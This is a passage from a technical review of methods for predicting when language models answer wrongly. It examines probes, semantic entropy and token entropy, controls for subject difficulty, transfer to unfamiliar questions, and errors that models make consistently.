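A stronger model can also predict another model's errors better than that model can, without training for the task. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model predicted the errors of four other models with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84, while those models predicted their own with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.72.

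#### Whether subject difficulty explains the results

Kapoor and colleagues consider whether their predictors only learn which topics tend to get wrong answers. They compare this to estimating how often a friend makes mistakes in a foreign language by recognising the language and looking up the friend's record in it, without understanding what the friend says.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether subject difficulty explained their predictors' performance by replacing the answers in the training data with different, incorrect ones while keeping the original marks. A predictor trained on this data can learn only how marks depend on questions. It did about as well as a probe trained on the real answers, but clearly worse than a full model fine-tuned on them. They therefore argue that subject difficulty does not fully explain the performance of their best predictors.

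The reply is right that the fine-tuned predictors must be using the match between question and answer. But Mistral does this kind of checking better than Llama on Llama's own answers, so the experiment does not show that any predictor uses information about what the answering model knows. The result is rather discouraging for probes, since a predictor that could learn only from the questions performed as well as the probes.

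### Questions on which models disagree

When two models nearly always get the same questions right and wrong, testing them on all questions can hardly show whether either has special access to its own knowledge. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies missed such access for this reason. Pairs of its three main models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters each, were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

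Ashuach and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states taken at the end of the question, before any answer. For each model, they compared a probe on its own hidden states with probes that predicted its correctness from other models' hidden states. On full test sets, the model's own probe had no reliable advantage. They then tested the same probes, without retraining, only on questions that one model of a pair had answered correctly and the other had not.

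On these questions, a model's own probe beat the best outside probe for all three models on all three factual datasets. The advantage was about 5% of the distance between the outside probe's AUROC and 1. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that a model retrieves facts as it processes the question. In mathematics, outside probes did as well or better.

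The difference between subjects makes sense because whether a model learned a particular fact depends partly on its training data, while the difficulty of a calculation depends mostly on the problem. A high AUROC on school mathematics therefore seems especially weak evidence that a probe detects anything specific to the model.

Even on factual questions, little of the probes' predictive power is specific to the model. The published differences imply that on TriviaQA, at the best layer, the three models' own probes had AUROCs of only about 0.53 to 0.59 on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, compared with about 0.75 to 0.78 on the full set. Nearly all of the probes' success came from questions that both models got right or both got wrong.

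Testing on the disputed questions also somewhat exaggerates the advantage of using a model's own activations. Because the models usually agree, a probe trained on all questions learns to treat signs that Gemma will answer correctly as signs that Llama will too. On the disputed questions, that inference is always wrong, which makes the probe less accurate than if it only lacked information about Llama. This could not happen if activations held no model-specific information, so the basic finding stands, but the size of the gap does not accurately measure how much a model's own activations add.

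Model-specific information need not be about the truth, either. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separated whether an answer is right from whether the model judges it to be right. The two usually coincide, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish them. Where they clearly conflicted, correctness probes often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, the signal that carried over between mathematics and factual recall followed the model's judgement. Such a probe might be useful for measuring what a model believes, but it will miss the model's confident mistakes.

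Probes contain some information about what the individual model knows, at least for facts. But the evidence on fitted scores mostly suggests that a predictor given only the question can achieve most of the probes' AUROC on familiar benchmarks.

### Testing scores within a subject

Scores that involve no training on marked answers need another kind of control, because they have no learned shortcuts to take away. The simplest is to compute the AUROC separately within each subject. Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025), in *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers*, did this for token entropy, the entropy of a model's probabilities for the next token at the point where it picks an answer option. They used about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in 14 categories. These are some of their AUROCs:

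| Questions | Qwen 72B | Qwen 1.5B | Phi-4 | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Biology | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Economics | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Law | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| History | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of the 14 categories | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Token entropy's AUROC hardly dropped when measured within subjects, so the measure does not work mainly by being higher in hard subjects. For Qwen 72B, the average within subjects was 0.75, against 0.77 overall. For Phi-4 and Mistral, it was slightly higher than the overall figure. By contrast, the encoder and probe lost 0.25 and 0.18 on ParaRel when they could no longer rely on familiar subjects.

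This is fairly good evidence that subject area does not explain token entropy's performance on MMLU-Pro, but the questions themselves still could. Biology includes easy and hard questions, so a score that reflected only how hard a question is for models in general could also do well within biology. Bao and colleagues found that semantic entropy rises with the share of other models that fail a problem, which makes this a real possibility for unfitted scores.

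Sychev and colleagues also had a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model judge how much reasoning each question required. For Qwen 72B, the AUROC was 0.79 on questions that needed few steps, 0.76 on the middle group and 0.73 on those that needed many. For Phi-4, it fell from 0.59 on questions that needed few steps to 0.53 on those that needed many. They conclude that entropy predicts errors in knowledge-dependent subjects but not in reasoning-dependent ones. The figure they give for mathematics, 0.55, comes from Phi-4. For Qwen 72B it was 0.73, so the relationship does not disappear in every model.

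Part of the decline may come from having the models pick an option directly. If a model has not worked through a long problem, its token entropy may be a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. However, *Complexity-aware fine-tuning* (2025) reports that step-by-step reasoning generally raised accuracy but lowered the AUROC of entropy-based scores.

#### Semantic entropy within types of question

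The closest test for semantic entropy comes from medicine. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) gave ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from 11 clinical specialties, sorted into six types such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. They sampled ten responses to each question, shuffling the options each time, and computed the entropy over the chosen options. Grouping responses by option avoids the errors of an entailment classifier.

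Semantic entropy was the best score overall, but how well it separated right answers from wrong ones varied considerably with the type of question, and it did worse on types where models made more errors. The smallest model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, had the best AUROC on every type despite having the lowest accuracy. Differences in difficulty between types cannot explain this lead, because the model led within each type.

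Differences between specialties could account for part of the overall AUROC that Testoni and Calixto report. They do not calculate how much, but their accuracy figures can be used to estimate how large that part could be. Llama 3.1 70B got between 75% and 93% of questions right in ten specialties and only 34% in speech and language pathology. A score that gave every question its specialty's error rate would have an AUROC of about 0.69 on these data, or about 0.61 without speech and language pathology.

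None of the ten models got more than 35% of the questions in that specialty right, where guessing gives 25%. Two of them got more than 80% right in every other specialty. A faulty answer key could explain this. If so, an uncertainty score could gain a good part of its AUROC from being high on these 130 unreliably marked questions. That would be the incomplete-label shortcut on a larger scale.

A dataset confined to one subject leaves less room for such effects. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Scientist QA, a set of questions about scientists. Uncertainty scores had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.58, and methods that read the model's activations had AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.66. Both ranges are far below the usual results on mixed benchmarks. But Scientist QA also targets cases where models can recall each relevant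 fact when asked for it separately and still get the question wrong, so the low figures may be due as much to the kind of error as to the narrow subject.

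## Whether the scores carry over to unfamiliar questions

A probe that has learned only which subjects a model is weak in should fail when the subjects change. Testing on unfamiliar questions is therefore one way to look for such shortcuts, but it is hard to know which questions are unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the web.

### What counts as unfamiliar

A photograph of a lorry is plainly unfamiliar to a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs. Few questions are that unfamiliar to a language model, and Ielanskyi and colleagues observe that researchers have to construct such questions artificially.

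A model can't have learned about events after its training data ended, so dates can help identify questions that are unfamiliar to it. But it is often unclear when the data ended. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that several models have more than one partial cutoff, possibly because different stages of training used text from different periods. Some models also give a cutoff date that is too early while making up events from long after the real one. A model also doesn't retain everything in its training data. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of how well models check citations, a Qwen model with training data up to June 2025 still did badly on papers from 2024 and 2025.

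Researchers use "unfamiliar" for at least three situations. A question may be new to a fitted detector, such as a probe, because the marked answers used to train it included nothing similar. It may be new to the model, which never learned the relevant fact. Or it may be a question that nobody can answer. A school arithmetic problem is new to a probe trained on trivia, even though the model's training data included thousands like it. A probe that fails on that problem might still be good at detecting when the model doesn't know a fact.

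### Questions new to the detector

In 2024, Kossen and colleagues compared their semantic entropy probes, which predict how much a model's sampled answers would vary, with probes trained on correctness labels. They used TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ Open and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the two kinds of probe did about equally well, with average AUROCs within 0.03 of each other. On datasets the probes weren't trained on, the semantic entropy probes' AUROCs were higher by 0.077 to 0.105 for very short answers, and by 0.022 and 0.062 for sentence-length ones. Computing semantic entropy from ten sampled answers worked better than either probe.

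The size of the shift is uncertain because the paper describes the design inconsistently. According to a figure caption, the probes train on all but one of the datasets, whereas according to the text they train on only one.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that correctness probes learn cues specific to a dataset, such as a subject where the model is weak, while the spread of a model's answers is a property of the model. But semantic entropy can also depend on the format of the question. BioASQ was the only dataset with many yes-or-no questions, and recognising them was enough to predict Llama 2 7B's semantic entropy well. The semantic entropy probes also had an especially large lead on BioASQ, some of which may have come from the question format.

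They also checked whether the probes respond to the information the model is given. Adding a passage with the answer to TriviaQA questions raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although it had never trained on questions with passages. This is a case of transfer, but the passage would make the questions easier for any model, as the Wikipedia article did in Kadavath and colleagues' test of P(IK).

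#### Probes that transfer only to similar questions

In a larger test, reported in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained linear correctness probes on each of seven datasets and tested each probe on the other six. Probes carried over among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which all ask for general facts, but not between these and the biology or mathematics datasets.

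The title refers to the directions of the probes. Two probes' lists of weights have a cosine similarity of 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Most pairs were below 0.5, which is too loose a standard for the paper's term "near-orthogonal". The hidden states contain 3,584 numbers, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3584}$, or 0.017, so a cosine of 0.4 is a substantial overlap. Cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how well probes transferred, although the paper treats the differences in direction as the cause of poor transfer. Since the numbers in a hidden state can be correlated, two probes could use different ones and still make similar predictions.

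The experiments with mixed training data are more informative. When Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially. They then combined the separate probes for those six datasets, choosing the weights that worked best on marked answers from the seventh, but the combination still did worse than a probe trained on the seventh alone. However, a single probe trained on all seven did only slightly worse than seven separate ones. So one direction can work for all seven datasets if the training data includes marked answers from each. We would expect this if the probe learned a separate cue for each kind of question.

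Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, found a similar pattern across 16 datasets. Most probes performed close to chance on datasets they weren't trained on. But with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, probes trained on any one of three sets of math word problems also worked on the other two, and probes often transferred between fact-lookup datasets. Sometimes a probe trained on a related dataset did better than one trained on the test dataset's own questions.

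Cohen and colleagues measured accuracy, which makes transfer look worse than AUROC would. A probe trained on easy questions might rank the answers to hard ones perfectly but still label nearly all of them correct. Some of the near-chance results could therefore come from a badly placed cut-off, though Azizian and colleagues' AUROCs show that the ranking often fails too.

#### A detector that recognised the task

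The most negative results come from Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. They studied RAGTruth, in which models answer questions about supplied text, summarise it, or turn structured data into prose. Annotators had marked 86% of Llama 2 7B's responses on the structured-data task as hallucinated, compared with 52% for question answering and 46% for summaries.

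A rule that flags every response on the data task and no others has an AUROC of 0.71 on the whole dataset. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the model's internal activity, reached 0.73. Within the three tasks, its AUROC was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for the data task, which is worse than guessing. Most of its apparent success therefore came from telling the tasks apart, which is easy because prompts for the data task contain a distinctive data format. A linear probe on the model's activations identified that task perfectly.

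Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where the overall AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. One linear probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on RAGTruth as a whole but 0.64 to 0.69 within single tasks, so it lost about half of its advantage over guessing even on the dataset it was trained on. Its AUROC on SQuAD was 0.51.

Even a method that isn't trained on labeled answers can depend on the dataset used to choose its settings. ReDeEP scored 0.62 on Dolly, another dataset with supplied text, when its settings were chosen on Dolly, and 0.50 when they were chosen on RAGTruth.

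Two papers from 2026 show that transfer to unfamiliar questions is still unreliable. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains a new kind of probe on two datasets and tests it on a third. The new probe usually beat a linear one on familiar datasets, but neither transferred reliably. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained in one domain did not work in others.

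#### Whether the choice of datasets explains the conflict

Differences between the datasets explain most of the disagreement among these studies. Probes tend to carry over when the old and new questions ask for the same kind of answer and models fail on them in similar ways. Moving from TriviaQA to Natural Questions changes little except the source of the questions. Moving from TriviaQA to GSM8K changes the errors from forgotten facts to calculation mistakes, and moving from RAGTruth to SQuAD changes the task, the length of the output and what counts as an error. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* also attributes poor transfer to differences in answer format and type of error.

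Similarity does not fully explain whether scores carry over. Azizian and colleagues' review of earlier work includes a case where adding negations to the test statements reduced a probe's accuracy by about 20%, even though the subject and facts stayed the same.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) is the counterexample. It reports scores of 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering in HaluEval after training on RAGTruth. Telling tasks apart also contributed less to the score than it did for ReDeEP, since the probe averaged 0.859 within tasks and 0.894 when the tasks were pooled. But these probes read the activations of a second model that is given the answer. They can learn whether a supplied text supports a statement, which is useful, but they have no access to the uncertainty of the model that wrote the statement.

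A probe that detects only missing facts should fail to transfer from trivia to arithmetic, because a multiplication error can occur without a missing fact. That failure is therefore weak evidence that a probe doesn't track knowledge. Failure to transfer between two sets of factual questions is stronger evidence, because a missing fact should produce the same signal in both.

Successful transfer is also ambiguous. An obscure name makes a question hard in both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, so a probe that recognised obscure names would transfer between them without detecting whether the model being tested knows the fact. Transfer rules out cues specific to one dataset, such as its format, but not cues shared across a type of question. To rule those out too, researchers could train a probe on one set of factual questions and test it on another, using only questions that exactly one of two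 models can answer.

#### Carrying over a threshold

Semantic entropy and other scores that need no training on marked answers avoid much of this difficulty, but a user still needs a threshold, and usually chooses it with marked answers. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well thresholds carry over for 19 methods. They used 500 marked answers to find the threshold that would catch a target share of errors, then measured the share it caught on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. They repeated this for every target from 0 to 100% and averaged the differences:

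$$\text{ARE} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r^* \in \mathcal{R}} |r^* - r|,$$

where $r^*$ is the target share, $r$ is the share caught, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of targets. A threshold that flagged everything, whatever the target, would have an average error of 0.5. These are some of the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model tested on TriviaQA:

| Score | Threshold from TriviaQA | Threshold from Natural Questions | Threshold from GSM8K |
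|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
| Degree score | 0.041 | 0.033 | 0.169 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |
| Stated confidence | 0.172 | 0.182 | 0.280 |
| Correctness probe | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.142 |

Thresholds for semantic entropy worked fairly well even when they were set on mathematics questions. The degree score, which had done better on familiar benchmarks, missed its target by an average of 17 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini, the errors for semantic entropy were no larger with thresholds from the other datasets than with those from TriviaQA.

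A score could measure a model's chance of error perfectly and still do badly on this test. Suppose most wrong answers in trivia come from questions where the model has a 90% chance of error, and most wrong answers in arithmetic from questions where it has a 30% chance. A threshold of 50% would then catch most errors in trivia but miss most of those in arithmetic. Poor results are a practical reason to choose thresholds using the kind of question the system will be used for, but they are weak evidence about whether the score tracks the model's knowledge.

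### Questions new to the model

A model should have high epistemic uncertainty about facts it has never learned. Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, running twelve uncertainty methods on Llama 2 7B with familiar and unfamiliar questions. The familiar questions came from CoQA and bAbIQA, which both supply a passage. The unfamiliar ones came from ALCUNA, which invents entities by altering the attributes of real ones. The researchers treated errors on the familiar questions as coming from aleatoric uncertainty and errors on ALCUNA as coming from epistemic uncertainty.

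The paper's own example contradicts the first half of that premise. In it, a bAbIQA passage describes people moving between rooms, and the question is where Sandra is. The question has one right answer, so its aleatoric uncertainty is zero. Random sampling may have produced a particular wrong answer, but that randomness comes from the model and its settings, not from the question.

The second half is more plausible, because the model can't have read about an invented species. But the researchers invited the model in the prompt to reply "I don't know", and they gave that reply the highest quality rating. A model that gave it every time would have a semantic entropy of zero and count as confident and right without knowing the answer. The test therefore partly measures how sure the model is that it should decline to answer. The ALCUNA questions also came without a passage, so familiarity isn't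 the only difference in the comparison.

Even without these problems, the results would not settle which methods detect missing knowledge, because they depend on who marks the answers. These are some of the prediction-rejection ratios on ALCUNA:

| Score | Human marks | Gemma as judge | Vicuna as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.711 | −0.131 | −0.163 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.647 | 0.313 | −0.499 |
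| P(True) | 0.334 | −0.032 | −0.752 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.334 | 0.414 | 0.479 |

Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden state lies from the average of a reference set, adjusted for how much that set varies in each direction. The paper concludes that P(True) and methods based on this distance are especially good on unfamiliar questions. Under human marks, however, they tied for the second-lowest result of the twelve. P(True) did much better on ALCUNA than on the familiar sets, where its ratios under human marks were −0.026 and −0.375, but most other methods beat it on ALCUNA.

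#### Invented people with telling surnames

Researchers can control what is new to a model by writing its training data. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, generated profiles of 20,000 people, with attributes such as birth city and employer. They trained small models on half of the profiles and kept others for testing. A surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$; otherwise the attribute was random. When $\rho$ was 0, some methods detected hallucinations well. As $\rho$ approached 0.9, perplexity, entropy and linear probes did much worse. The same happened when the researchers trained an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters on the profiles.

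A small calculation explains why. If there are $K$ possible cities, the best guess about a stranger is the city linked to the surname, which is right with probability

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}.$$

With 100 cities and no correlation, every city is equally likely and the entropy is 4.6 nats. When the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9, the best guess is right about 90% of the time and the entropy falls to 0.78 nats. A model that has memorized a person's city has an entropy near zero, so the correlation shrinks the entropy gap between memorizing and guessing by more than four-fifths.

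The model has learned nothing about the stranger in either case, but its confidence at $\rho = 0.9$ is justified if strangers follow the same pattern. An uncertainty score that accurately reflected this confidence would be low, so it would miss the one stranger in ten who breaks the pattern. This limits how well the scores can detect errors, but it does not show that they are inaccurate measures of the model's belief.

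Teaching models to decline did not solve the problem. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained models to reply "I don't know" about unknown people. When correlations were stronger, the models declined less often and answered questions about known people less accurately. Models with a billion parameters did no better in this respect than models with 100 million.

They looked for the same effect on SimpleQA by measuring how often the people and things in a question appear in the same Wikipedia articles as those in the model's answer. When the overlap was high, models including GPT-5 stated higher confidence and repeated their answers more consistently. For two open models, detection was barely better than guessing in the group with the highest overlap. Some decline was to be expected, because confidence rises with overlap, so grouping answers by overlap leaves less variation in confidence within each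 group.

#### Events after training

Researchers could test uncertainty scores on real events instead of invented facts by asking a model who won the same annual prize in years before and after its training cutoff. The questions would be nearly identical in form, so a sharp rise in the score at the cutoff would reflect missing knowledge. Using two models with different cutoffs would strengthen the test, since only the newer one could have learned about the years in between. If the older model's score rose for those years but not for earlier ones, neither the difficulty of the question nor a general weakness of the older model would explain the rise.

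*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) comes close to this design. For 2,226 facts, it compares what GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B claim to know with what they can answer. It also includes models trained only on text from before fixed dates, so their cutoffs are certain. But it runs each prompt only once per model, so it tests claims of knowledge, not agreement among samples.

*HALLMARK* tests another kind of self-assessment by asking models to identify fabricated citations. The rates at which GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large and Llama 4 Maverick marked real papers as fake rose by 35 to 62 percentage points when the papers were recent. These models apparently often treated having no record of a paper as meaning that it did not exist. A verdict of "fake" therefore does not show that a model recognises the limits of its own knowledge.

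Facts that change are a harder case than new ones. Kang and colleagues point out that a model's answer can become outdated while its uncertainty score stays the same. A model asked who currently holds an office may name the previous holder every time. That answer was once right and is now wrong, but the model and its degree of belief have not changed. A test on recent events would have to separate questions whose answers have changed from questions that had no earlier answer, because a score computed from the model alone could respond to new events but not to changed answers.

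### Questions nobody can answer

Some researchers test uncertainty scores on questions that no model should be able to answer, so they don't need to know what a particular model has learned. Known-Unknowns collects unanswerable and controversial questions, and SelfAware mixes unanswerable questions with answerable ones. Ielanskyi and colleagues used Known-Unknowns and SQuADv2, which includes 5,945 questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. An uncertainty score passes if it is higher on the unanswerable questions, so nobody has to mark the model's answers.

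The labels in such a test depend only on the question and are the same for every model, whatever it has learned. A predictor given only the question could in principle get an AUROC of 1, so a high AUROC cannot show that a score tracks differences in what models know.

A low AUROC is just as hard to interpret. The test counts high semantic entropy as a success, so a model that invents ten different answers passes. A model that replies "nobody knows" all ten times has zero entropy and fails, even though it may understand the question perfectly. And on SQuADv2, a model may know from memory an answer that the passage leaves out.

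The uncertainty may not be epistemic either. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe Known-Unknowns as questions likely to have controversial answers in training texts. If a model's answers vary in the same proportions as the answers in those texts, and the texts are treated as the true distribution, its uncertainty is entirely aleatoric by Tomov and colleagues' definition. By contrast, more information could eventually settle a question about the future.

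#### Shuffled passages

Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested scores on damaged input. They moved some of the words in CoQA and SQuADv2 passages to random positions and checked whether uncertainty rose with the share of words moved. This test comes closer to holding the question fixed while varying the available information. But shuffling also makes the text strange, and that alone could raise a score.

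Methods ranked differently on shuffled passages than everywhere else. Dividing by answer length helped both perplexity and semantic entropy there, but Ielanskyi and colleagues report that it was harmful in practically every other setting, including ordinary and unanswerable questions. Their summary is too broad for semantic entropy on ordinary questions, because in their own average over several judges, the length-normalised version was among the top three far more often than the unnormalised one.

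Answer length was also a very strong indicator of shuffling. Ielanskyi and colleagues leave the cause open, but a model given a scrambled passage might well write a longer reply explaining that it can't find the answer. Length would then show that the model had detected the scrambling, even if it was quite certain about its reply. P(True) did not stand out on any of the tasks.

A system that needs to decline unanswerable questions or reject corrupted documents can use whichever score works best on these tests. To show that the score measures epistemic uncertainty, researchers would still need to compare models with different knowledge.

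## Wrong answers that a model gives consistently

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times how long a goldfish can remember something, and all ten answers mean "about three seconds". This is a common misconception, since goldfish can remember things for weeks or months. The ten answers form one group with probability 1, so semantic entropy is $-1\log 1 = 0$, the majority share is 1 and the degree score is 0. A model that answers the type 1 diabetes question with "insulin" all ten times gets the same scores, so no threshold could flag the goldfish answer without flagging the insulin answer too.

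How far such errors lower the AUROC depends on how common they are. If a share $f$ of the wrong answers are consistent, the overall AUROC is

$$A = f A_{\text{consistent}} + (1-f) A_{\text{other}},$$

where each term on the right compares one kind of wrong answer with the same set of right answers.

### How common they are

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted an error as consistent if 15 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely token. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore make up a greater share of larger models' errors.

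The definition also includes some errors to which the model assigns lower probability. Suppose a single token determines which of two answers the model gives, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 its probability rises to 0.94, and 15 samples will all give the wrong answer about 40% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then built test sets that combined right answers with only one kind of error. These are the ranges of AUROC over both datasets and four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

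| Method | Inconsistent errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token log-probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

Semantic entropy's performance collapsed almost entirely because of how the researchers selected the wrong answers. They picked ones whose samples all agreed, which guarantees that nearly all of them have an entropy close to zero. P(True) and the probes played no part in the selection, so their smaller drops in performance are better evidence that consistent errors are hard to detect. The probes still did fairly well, but they may only have detected the kinds of question that mislead models, since the study did not compare them with a predictor that sees only the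 question.

For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.44 on consistent errors and 0.91 on other errors. The overall AUROC would be 0.86 if one in ten wrong answers were consistent, and 0.56 if three in four were. Ou and colleagues found an AUROC of about 0.56 for the degree score on the much larger DeepSeek-V3, and a high share of consistent errors could explain that result.

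### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can also be consistently wrong about something it gets right when asked differently. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for such cases in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They kept only questions that a model answered correctly every time under a plain prompt, once using the most likely tokens and five times with random sampling. They then asked the same questions using two other prompts. In one, the user asks for help with a big school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Bob, who only needs to pass a test, answers questions from his smarter friend Alice.

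Some of the answers were now wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the first answer token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. Tuning models to follow instructions made the problem worse. In the school-project setting, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the tuned version, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

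The 10% to 40% is a share of the errors that these prompts caused, so it does not estimate how common confident mistakes are in general. Any imperfect threshold would also classify some errors as certain. To show that noise did not explain all the confident errors, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same questions produced them in both settings. When certainty was measured with semantic entropy, the overlap was 7% to 27% of the combined set, compared with 3% to 11% for randomly chosen errors. Certainty on a wrong answer therefore seems to be a fairly stable feature of how a model handles a question, though this does not make these errors a separate kind.

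Another problem with the Bob prompt is that a model may answer wrongly because it is playing a weak student. This objection applies less to the school-project prompt.

Varying the prompt should expose errors that depend on the prompt. If a model always answers correctly under a plain prompt and always gives the same wrong answer under another, each prompt alone gives a semantic entropy of zero, but pooling equal numbers of samples from both gives $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Pooling would not detect the goldfish misconception if the model repeats it under every prompt.

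### False claims in longer answers

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, tested semantic entropy on claims in long answers from four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Claude searched the web and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. In answers that contained both kinds, a claim was more likely to be unsupported if it followed an unsupported claim than if it followed a supported one. It was 1.08 times as likely in the smallest model and 1.71 times as likely in the largest.

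To score a claim, Chakrabarti took 25 other answers to the same prompt and had an entailment model decide whether each supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The score was the entropy of the proportions of answers in these three categories. It was 28% to 34% lower for unsupported claims that followed directly on the first unsupported claim than for that first claim, although there were nearly four times as many of the later claims.

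A claim can get a low score here even if the model doesn't keep repeating it. If one answer invents a detail and none of the other 25 mentions it, all 25 count as neither supporting nor contradicting it, and the entropy is zero. Semantic entropy is supposed to detect such arbitrary inventions. Later claims could easily have this problem more often, because they elaborate on a detail that the other answers lack. Farquhar and colleagues avoided it by writing new questions about each claim and sampling answers to those. The comparison also covers only unsupported claims, so it doesn't show how well the score separates them from supported ones. It is better evidence of a weakness in this version of the method than of consistent errors.

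### Strong associations that look like knowledge

A model may be confident in its errors because it produces them in the same way as it produces facts. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago. Obama's name often appears near "Chicago" in training texts, and the same association produces a correct answer when the question is where he studied or worked.

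One experiment tested two models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. After marking the answers, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the person's name to the position where the model writes its answer. If this changed the model's output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated", meaning that it depended heavily on what the model had linked to that name. They called all other errors "unassociated". Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

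The associated errors' internal states largely overlapped with those of correct answers, while the unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. These are Llama's AUROCs for telling each kind of error from correct answers:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
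| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Page views, shown in the last row, contain no information about the model, yet they detected unassociated errors slightly better than agreement among samples did, and nearly as well as the probes. Much of what looks like a model's awareness of its ignorance could therefore come from how famous the person is. When fame did not help predict errors, every signal did much worse.

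Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the researchers selected errors that depend on the name at least as much as correct answers do. They acknowledge this for the attention results, and other measurements, such as the strength of the model's representation of the name, showed the same resemblance. The best probe's score of 0.69 means the internal states may still carry some information about truth, although the probe could have achieved part of that score by recognising which of the four relations the question asked about.

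Associated errors are not always consistent. Agreement reached an AUROC of 0.62 on them, and it could not have done better than chance if the samples had always agreed on these errors. But the two problems have a similar effect on benchmarks. Associated errors were 16% of Llama's errors, so the formula above gives agreement an overall AUROC of about 0.80, which hides the 0.62. They were about 1% of errors on the least popular people and nearly 30% on the most popular. A test made up of questions about obscure subjects would therefore overstate how well the scores work for users who mostly ask about well-known ones.

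The researchers also trained Llama to decline questions it got wrong while still answering those it got right. It declined 82% of new questions of the same kind after training on unassociated errors, but only 33% after training on associated errors.

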